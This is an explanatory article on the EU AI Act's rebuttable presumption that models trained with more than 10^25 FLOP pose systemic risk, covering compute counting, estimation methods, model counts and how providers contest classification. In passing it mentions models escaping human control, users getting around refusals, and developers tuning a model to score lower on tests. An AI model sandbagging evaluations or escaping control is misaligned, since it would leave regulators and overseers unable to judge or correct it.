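# Rebuttable presumptions of dangerous capability in AI law and developer frameworks

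## What a rebuttable presumption is and why AI rules use them

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once someone has shown another, unless the affected party proves otherwise. Lawyers know such presumptions from disputes over letters, marriages and property titles. Several AI rules now use them to identify which models need special care. The clearest example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since.

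Suppose a company expects to use 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train a new model. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of such steps used to train it. For scale, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 processor at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, a thousand of these processors would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

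Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross this threshold, even if there is no model yet to test.

The presumption concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the language models behind chatbots do. A large model is not necessarily general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but does not qualify because it can only transcribe speech. A general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact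 capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that can cause large-scale harm in the EU. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which are a model escaping human control, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

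The company would be the model's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, even if the only basis for that classification is a count of arithmetic steps. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines.

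### The six parts of a presumption

A presumption of this kind has six parts. The *trigger* is the fact that activates it, in this case training compute above 10^25 FLOP. The *presumed fact* is what the decision-maker must then take as true, here that the model has high-impact capabilities, which places it in the systemic-risk class. The third part is *who may rebut*. Under Article 52, the provider may do so when it notifies the Commission (European Commission, *Article 52*).

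For the *evidence admitted*, Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk. Under its guidelines, the European Commission will not release a model from the class on the basis of the provider's existing or planned safeguards, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider must still manage it. The *decision-maker* is the Commission.

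The last part is *what applies meanwhile*. Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's obligations. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end when the provider learns of the decision. If filing did suspend the obligations, a provider with a weak case could avoid them for months just by filing. Under the current rule, even a provider with a strong case must comply while the Commission deliberates.

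### Rules that resemble a presumption

A fixed legal threshold also starts from a simple fact, but it leaves no room to argue about what that fact means. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to notify the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company could dispute the arithmetic, but it could not avoid the requirement by showing that its model was harmless. The conclusive presumption in evidence law is similar. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions* distinguishes it from true presumptions because the court must accept the assumption "regardless of the strength of the opposing evidence". The article also distinguishes presumptions from inferences, which a court may draw from a fact but need not.

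An ordinary duty to test also differs from a presumption, because it does not by itself establish what to assume about a model before the results arrive. For example, one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to having run its first dangerous-capability evaluations by the time it deploys models beyond the current frontier in coding. That commitment sets a deadline for testing. Some proposals call for more than tests. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describes the safety case, a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer that owes a safety case has a burden much like that of a provider rebutting a presumption, but the burden applies from the start, without a trigger.

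Presumptions can also work in the developer's favour. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show that it doesn't. Voluntary codes offer a weaker benefit. According to Help Net Security, more than 180 organisations have signed the Commission's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Signing gives them a documented way to demonstrate compliance, but the underlying legal duties also apply to organisations that haven't signed.

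### Two kinds of burden

Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, report the common view that a presumption shifts the burden of proof from one party to the other. That burden is traditionally divided into two kinds, though they note that recent formal models of legal argument add a third.

The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a point at all. For example, California law presumes that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter arrived, and an addressee who denies it must first present some evidence that it did not (Justia, *2010 California Code*, 2010).

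The party that bears the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, California law presumes that a ceremonial marriage is valid, and a person who challenges the marriage must prove that it is not (Justia, *2009 California Evidence Code*).

Once the addressee has produced evidence that could support a finding in his favour, the presumption about the letter drops away, and under Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604* the court weighs the evidence "without regard to the presumption". The presumption about the marriage, by contrast, stays in force until the challenger proves his case. California reserves this stronger kind for rules that serve a public policy beyond the dispute at hand, and the examples in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 605* include the stability of titles to property. A presumption about dangerous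 AI models plainly serves a policy of that sort. However, California's categories do not govern EU law, and the AI Act's wording leaves room for dispute about which of the two burdens a provider carries.

### Why rule-makers presume instead of measuring

An alternative to a presumption would be to test each model and regulate the ones that turn out to be dangerous. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, including things its developer does not want it to do, such as helping a user make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Good evaluations take a lot of work. Heim and Koessler argue that a comprehensive one should involve fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected material) and applying other enhancements, so that testers see its full abilities. The methods are also still developing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*,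 the AI Office asks experts for input on evaluating systemic-risk models.

Timing is a harder problem for evaluations than cost. Testers cannot fully evaluate a model until it has been trained, but a regulator might want some precautions, such as protection against theft, in place during training. Training compute can be estimated much earlier. According to recital 112 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, providers allocate computing resources before training starts and so can know in advance whether they will cross the compute threshold. The recital, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, adds that early notice matters especially for models whose developers plan an open-source release, because compliance may be harder to secure once such a model is public.

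Even complete testing may not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how two companies responded to inconclusive tests. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, both from 2025, as "high capability" and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution because it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, although testing had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, because the company could not rule out that further testing would. Both companies responded to uncertainty with more protection. A rebuttable presumption sets this response in advance, and when it is part of a law, the company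 no longer decides how to respond to the uncertainty.

The second reason is that the developer has the evidence. When a provider contests its classification, the European Commission advises it to submit the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples, data processing methods and expected use of tools, along with actual or forecast test results. An outsider could reconstruct little of this. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) applies similar reasoning to US copyright disputes over models derived from unlawfully trained ones. It proposes that the developer bear the burden of persuasion on whether its model is untainted by the unlawful training, because the records of the model's origins are "uniquely within the developer's control". As precedent, it cites a US patent rule that, after a threshold showing by the patent holder, makes an accused manufacturer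 prove that it used a different process. The reasoning also applies to safety, but less strongly, because a developer knows its training records completely but may be nearly as uncertain as the regulator about what its model can do. Placing the burden on the developer is still reasonable because it is better placed to find out.

The third reason is that a simple trigger is easy to check. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can calculate training compute from the model's specifications or from hardware records, and that the companies renting out the computers can verify the figure without seeing the model's design. Developers also can't easily cut training compute without making the model worse, whereas they might tune a model to score lower on a particular test without losing much real ability. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing time for a final training run cost about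 $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, so a threshold at this level excludes most small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar view and names ease of use as the main reason legislators chose compute, though it acknowledges that compute identifies potentially dangerous systems imperfectly.

### The objection to the trigger

Compute thresholds track risk imperfectly. Heim and Koessler, who defend these thresholds, explain that training compute correlates with loss (a measure of how large a model's errors are on its training task), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the errors accumulate, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Improvements after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute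 would. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions can respond. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions about which risks are acceptable.

Rebuttal lets a provider present evidence that a model caught by the threshold is harmless. It doesn't help when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because no presumption arises, so the regulator needs a separate power to reach that model.

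The European Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the most advanced models improve, but the compute figure of 10^25 stays the same until the Commission amends it. Heim and Koessler estimate that compute for leading training runs grows about fourfold each year. If that growth continues and the figure doesn't change, more and more models will cross it without being among the most advanced.

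Whether this is a serious defect depends on which duties the trigger imposes. Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure should bring only light or provisional duties, and that regulators should use compute as a first filter, then assess models more closely to decide which safeguards they need. They judge the AI Act to be largely consistent with that advice. A duty to notify fits it easily. The duties to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report incidents are heavier, and they apply before the Commission has accepted or rejected any of the provider's arguments against the presumption. The case for attaching them to a crude trigger therefore depends on providers being able to rebut the presumption in practice. If they almost never could, it would work as a fixed threshold, and the crudeness of the trigger would go uncorrected.

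### Where the mechanisms differ

Other rules combine the same elements differently. For example, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model itself becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a figure from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can separately designate models that the compute trigger misses, through a decision instead of a presumption. California's bill SB 1047 never became law. The table includes the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms, for comparison.

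| Mechanism | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: systemic-risk presumption | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| AI Act: designation | Commission's own initiative, or an alert from its scientific panel | European Commission |
| AI Act: modified models | Modification using more than a third of the original training compute | European Commission |
| AI Act: exit from high-risk status | Use in an area that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment | The provider, subject to review by national authorities |
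| Digital Markets Act: gatekeeper presumption | Financial size and user numbers above set levels | European Commission |
| SB 1047: limited duty exemption | Training run above the bill's compute threshold | The developer, certifying to a state agency |
| Safety frameworks: unevaluated models | Missing or overdue evaluation | The developer |
| Safety frameworks: comparison with a reference model | New model that would otherwise need a full assessment | The developer |

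## The training-compute trigger in the EU AI Act

Article 51(1) defines systemic-risk models by their capabilities or impact, not by their training compute. A general-purpose model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the Commission can include models below the compute threshold.

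Article 51(2) contains the presumption, which applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (measures that amend details of a law) when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. These acts can also add benchmarks and indicators.

In principle, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could enter the systemic-risk class because tests show it to be among the most advanced. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines left the choice of tests to future delegated acts. Until the Commission adopts them, a provider's duty to notify depends on compute alone, whether the provider trained the model itself or modified someone else's. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note put the criteria for systemic risk among the items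 it had "de-prioritised" for the year. Most classification therefore depends on compute for now, although the Act was designed to give it a supporting role.

### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines without a compute figure. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because image and video generators can at least produce a wide range of content. A chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet the criterion.

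The 10^23 FLOP threshold is based on recital 98 of the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters and got values from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and falls below the threshold, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, is above the threshold.

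The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that several of its earlier reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update from July 2026, still gives 10^23 as the current figure.

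The criterion is only indicative and has exceptions in both directions. A model above the line is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP to read text aloud, sharpen images or write music from prompts. A model below the line is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission gives no example of such a model, and the one language model below the line in its examples, trained with 10^22 FLOP, cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks.

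The Commission guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models works much like a rebuttable presumption, but with less legal weight. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Developers decide for themselves whether their models are general-purpose, without filing arguments and waiting for an answer. When the guidelines appeared, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it.

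### What counts as training compute

According to Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute includes the compute used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission applies this rule to common cases in the annex to its guidelines.

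| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Testing that does not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Training a larger parent model whose abilities the new one acquires through distillation |
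| Fine-tuning by the provider | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during fine-tuning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Generating synthetic data can add a great deal of compute to the total. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a single move and about 10^11 to train on it. A count limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

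The Commission counts training compute more narrowly for models outside the systemic-risk class. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whereas for the 10^25 threshold it counts the cumulative total. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic data could have two quite different figures for one model, because generating the data counts only toward the cumulative total.

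The count also continues after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model from the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to improve it over the following year, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, even though the model was below the threshold at release. Providers whose first estimate is below the threshold therefore have to keep monitoring the total. Work by a different company falls under the separate one-third rule for modified models.

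### Two ways to estimate it

In the guidelines' annex, the European Commission describes two methods. The hardware-based method uses

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is average utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

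A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation, or about 3.46 × 10^23 per day. After 28 days the total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25. After 30 days it is 1.04 × 10^25, just above it, so two more days of training trigger the legal presumption that the model is among the most advanced. Better engineering that raised utilisation to 42% would also put the 28-day run over the threshold, at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

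The architecture-based method starts from the model instead of the machines. A neural network learns through forward passes, which produce predictions, and backward passes, which calculate how to adjust the parameters. The provider multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each one. For many large language models this reduces to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The factor of 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The shortcut suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would overstate the compute of a model that uses only some of them at a time.

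Providers may use either method or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The margin is sensible, since a provider often has to make its first estimate before training starts. But in the example it is much wider than the gap between the two totals. A company that reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.26 × 10^25, and one that reports 1.04 × 10^25 could have used as little as 7.3 × 10^24.

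Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of training-compute estimates and found that the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which at that average gap differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. They would also excuse providers from detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. The Commission's guidelines contain neither requirement.

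None of this matters for a model well above the threshold. Close to it, two companies that did the same work could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about whether the presumption applies. This is tolerable if a model that barely exceeds the threshold has a realistic chance of leaving the class, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold when a provider contests its classification.

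### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but that it can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from spring 2025, so the number must be higher now. The count also includes models that may not carry legal duties, since it covers models anywhere in the world and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, that was still in training.

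The list shows how little outsiders know about these models' training compute. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they must be above the threshold. It estimated several others from benchmark scores (results on standard tests). When Epoch tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the threshold.

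Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so the Commission's 30% margin could put them below the threshold. The developer of Inflection-2 reported exactly 10^25, and the Act requires more than that. xAI's Grok-3 has the highest estimate, at 4.6 × 10^26. The presumption applies equally to all of them, even though the largest run used about 46 times as much compute as the smallest.

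Forecasters expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would limit the count only for a while. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only models notable enough for its database, and warns that the real totals are likely to be larger once a threshold falls well behind the leading models.

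These projections extend past trends, so a slowdown in spending on large training runs would make them too high. But the count can only rise, because models already above the threshold don't drop off the list when better ones appear.

### Compute as a sign of capability

In 2024 Heim and Koessler judged compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. The 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, which Heim co-wrote, still describes compute as the best available proxy before deployment. The main evidence is the correlation between compute and loss, which the study illustrates with data on 231 language models. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to cut costs, so the leading models have kept getting larger.

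But Erben and colleagues also report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. One cause is the growth of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follow pre-training. They estimate that one form of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B, a 2024 Meta model, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Post-training took about 20% of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, and improved its reasoning much more than that share would suggest. The researchers caution that this is a single data point and say they probably would not have foreseen the change a year earlier.

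The Commission's definition counts reinforcement learning because it contributes to the model's capabilities. But 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more capability than the same amount of further pre-training, so models trained with equal compute can no longer be assumed to be roughly equal in capability. Epoch AI has also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. This undermines the use of compute to rank models but does little to undermine the 10^25 threshold, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 would have needed less than a sixth of that to avoid the presumption.

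Erben and colleagues conclude that compute weakly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any one task. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, developers once needed models with about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy. Training on well-chosen synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% of the compute of its original training. Smaller models still seem less flexible than larger ones across different subjects. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, reasoning improves across many benchmarks at about 1.6 billion parameters.

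The Act's term "high-impact capabilities" seems to refer to general ability, which training compute tracks tolerably well. But several of the systemic risks the Commission has in mind, such as hacking or help with a biological weapon, depend on particular abilities, which compute tracks badly. A small model trained intensively for one dangerous task might stay far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

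Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. The small model gains some of the larger model's abilities, but its provider need not count the compute used to train the larger model. The provider must count only the compute used to generate the outputs, and only if they are not public, so a distilled model's total can greatly understate the compute behind its abilities. The larger model's training is excluded because many small models can be distilled from one large model, and counting its full training compute toward each would put even weak ones over the threshold.

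Compute spent at run time doesn't count toward the trigger. Models such as o1 use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard questions when they use more. A provider could double the time its model spends on each question without adding to the training total.

The presumption can also cover models that are less capable than their compute suggests. The Commission requires a provider that merges two models to add up the compute used to train both. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies. Erben and colleagues note that capabilities do not rise in proportion when developers merge models, and they worry that such rules could discourage useful techniques.

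A developer can't easily shrink a training run without weakening the model, but it might move work into categories that don't count toward the threshold. For example, the guidelines' wording exempts the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, so a provider near the threshold might lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Having to share that data with competitors would probably deter most companies. Erben and colleagues expect that each new definition will create similar incentives and that regulators will have to keep revising the counting rules.

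Checking the reported compute figures is another problem. Regulators could compare the two estimation methods, look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, protect whistleblowers, or ask cloud companies for records. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the current Act lets regulators obtain these records.

Most critics who want something better than compute have not found a full replacement. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now and prefers it to the amount of training data, since the quality of data matters more than its volume. It asks for a capability-based test as an additional option but concedes that benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack a standard method. The Joint Research Centre (2025) has published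 outside studies on several alternatives, including ways to identify high-impact capabilities directly, but its editors acknowledge that there is no clear scientific consensus yet. The weakness of the alternatives is a good reason to keep compute as the trigger, but it does not show that 10^25 is the right number.

### Whether to move the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the Act's training-compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also propose that the enforcing authority review the threshold twice a year. They are outside experts, and the Commission has not endorsed their views.

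On Epoch's forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027, more than the study's own target. The study also suggests setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would adapt better. Under that rule, Epoch's estimates, with Grok-3 as the largest run, would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate exceeded it. However, a company could not know when it started planning a model which rules would apply when it finished, because one very large run by a competitor could release it from the presumption.

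There is also disagreement about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Because algorithms keep improving, a regulator that wanted to cover every model at a given level of ability would have to keep lowering it. A regulator that wanted to follow the leading models would have to raise it. One with limited staff, or one that believed society had adapted to older models, might also raise it. The Act's definition favours raising it, because it ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models. But a model does not become less dangerous just because better ones exist. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2025 can still do so in 2028, and if the threshold rises above it, the model will stay under systemic-risk oversight only if the Commission designates it.

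In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, he reported, but the Commission had not committed to one. The internal note that LexisNexis described in February did list a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. In July, lawmakers amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's version of Article 51 consolidated to 27 July 2026, which includes those amendments.

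## Contesting the classification before the Commission

As long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP and the largest training runs keep growing, more and more models above it will be far less capable than the leading ones. Article 52 of the AI Act lets providers argue that these models do not belong in the systemic-risk class. The only opportunity it expressly gives them is when they notify the Commission, which for many providers happens before the model exists.

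### From estimate to decision

The European Commission asks providers, in its guidelines, to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days. On 1 March it makes this estimate and finds that the run will cross the threshold. From that day, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission.

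| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company estimates 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 15 March at the latest | It notifies the Commission and attaches any arguments against the classification |
| 1 April | Pre-training begins |
| 1 May | The run passes 10^25 FLOP and the systemic-risk obligations begin |
| 30 June | Pre-training ends |
| No fixed date | The Commission decides on the arguments |

The notification must give the expected compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Rounding can hide a small overshoot, since a provider that expects to use 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would report 1.0 × 10^25, the threshold itself. Providers send these documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

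Under Article 52, as consolidated on the European Commission's site, a provider may present arguments against the classification "with its notification". The article provides for no later occasion, so the notification deadline is in effect also the deadline for contesting the classification.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments after assessing them, it first sends the company a draft decision so that the company can respond. The company may also see the Commission's file, within the limits of confidentiality and business secrecy. Both rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give competitors, customers or outside researchers a role in the procedure.

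They also set no deadline for the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed procedural rules, but they cover evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, not challenges to a classification. A provider that faces a fine, for example for breaking a systemic-risk obligation, has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It can submit up to 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's documents without redactions. A company answering a draft finding that systemic-risk obligations apply to it in the first place has no fixed response period. The right to be heard still requires a reasonable time, but the company can't know in advance how long that will be.

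### Arguing from forecasts

On 15 March the company has to describe the abilities of a model that it will not finish training until the end of June. The European Commission asks for whatever information the provider has at the time of notification, and it accepts forecasts of benchmark results, such as those from scaling analyses. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small models by the same method, tests them, and extends the trend to the full training run.

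As a hypothetical example of such a forecast, suppose trial models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 40%, 50% and 60% on a test, so each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. The planned run uses 30 times as much compute as the biggest trial, so the trend predicts a score of about 75%, since log10(30) is about 1.48. If the best models on the market score 92%, the company seems to have a strong case.

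The gap is less certain than it looks. Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. On the same trend, this would add between 7 and 13 points and put the finished model at 82% to 88%. Benchmark scores also rarely rise in a straight line. Erben and colleagues found that compute predicts average performance much better than performance on a single task, so this kind of forecast is weak evidence about any one dangerous ability.

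Notifying early also gives a company a chance to avoid the obligations entirely. They start only when the model meets the legal condition, which in the example happens on 1 May, when the run passes 10^25 FLOP. A company that notifies on 15 March gives the Commission 47 days to accept its arguments before then, although the Commission doesn't have to decide that quickly.

The company can't lawfully wait for better evidence before notifying the Commission. If it trains the model without notifying, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model, and the obligations apply from when the model met the condition rather than from the date of the designation. The Commission may also fine the company for failing to notify.

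A provider whose model crosses the threshold after release is in a better position to contest the classification. For example, a provider might release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and, a year later, plan further training that will bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25. When it notifies the Commission, it can submit real test results for the version already in use. The total exceeds the threshold by only 5%, and the Commission will compare the model with competitors that are a year newer.

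If the Commission rejects a provider's forecasts and later measurements prove them right, Article 52 gives the provider no express right to try again. Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4), a procedure meant mainly for models below the compute threshold. A provider that notified the Commission on time that its model exceeded the threshold therefore has a weaker claim to reassessment than one whose model the Commission designated. The Commission might be willing to reconsider if a provider sent it test results, but neither the article nor the guidelines describe such a request.

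### Two ways to rebut

A provider can argue that its model does not have high-impact capabilities, or will not have them once it is trained. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present such risks. Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that, because of its specific characteristics, it presents no systemic risk.

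The European Commission explains in some detail what the capability argument requires. For the no-risk argument, it says that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and accepts that exceptions may exist, but it gives no example. It rules out arguments based on existing or planned safeguards because the underlying risk remains.

A provider may train a model to refuse requests for help planning a cyberattack, even though the model is capable of helping. Users may find ways around the refusals, and a later update may weaken them by accident. The Act requires providers of models in the class to keep testing for such failures. If working refusals were enough to leave the class, the provider would no longer have to check that they still worked. The safeguards still count towards the provider's duty to mitigate risk.

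The rule is harder to apply to choices that a developer makes during training. If a company removes detailed virology texts from its training data so that the model never learns how to modify a pathogen, it could call this a characteristic of the model, since the knowledge is absent and users can't elicit it. The Commission could instead call it a mitigation, and its guidelines don't settle the question. They do list data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, which helps the company a little. But the model might still match the leading ones in everything else, so the capability argument would probably fail and the company would have to rely on the no-risk argument, where the exclusion of safeguards applies.

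A provider might instead argue that few people use its model, though the Act's definition of systemic risk makes this difficult. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. Showing that a model has small reach addresses only the first of these grounds. A specialised model with a thousand users could still have foreseeable effects on public health if one of them used it to make a pathogen.

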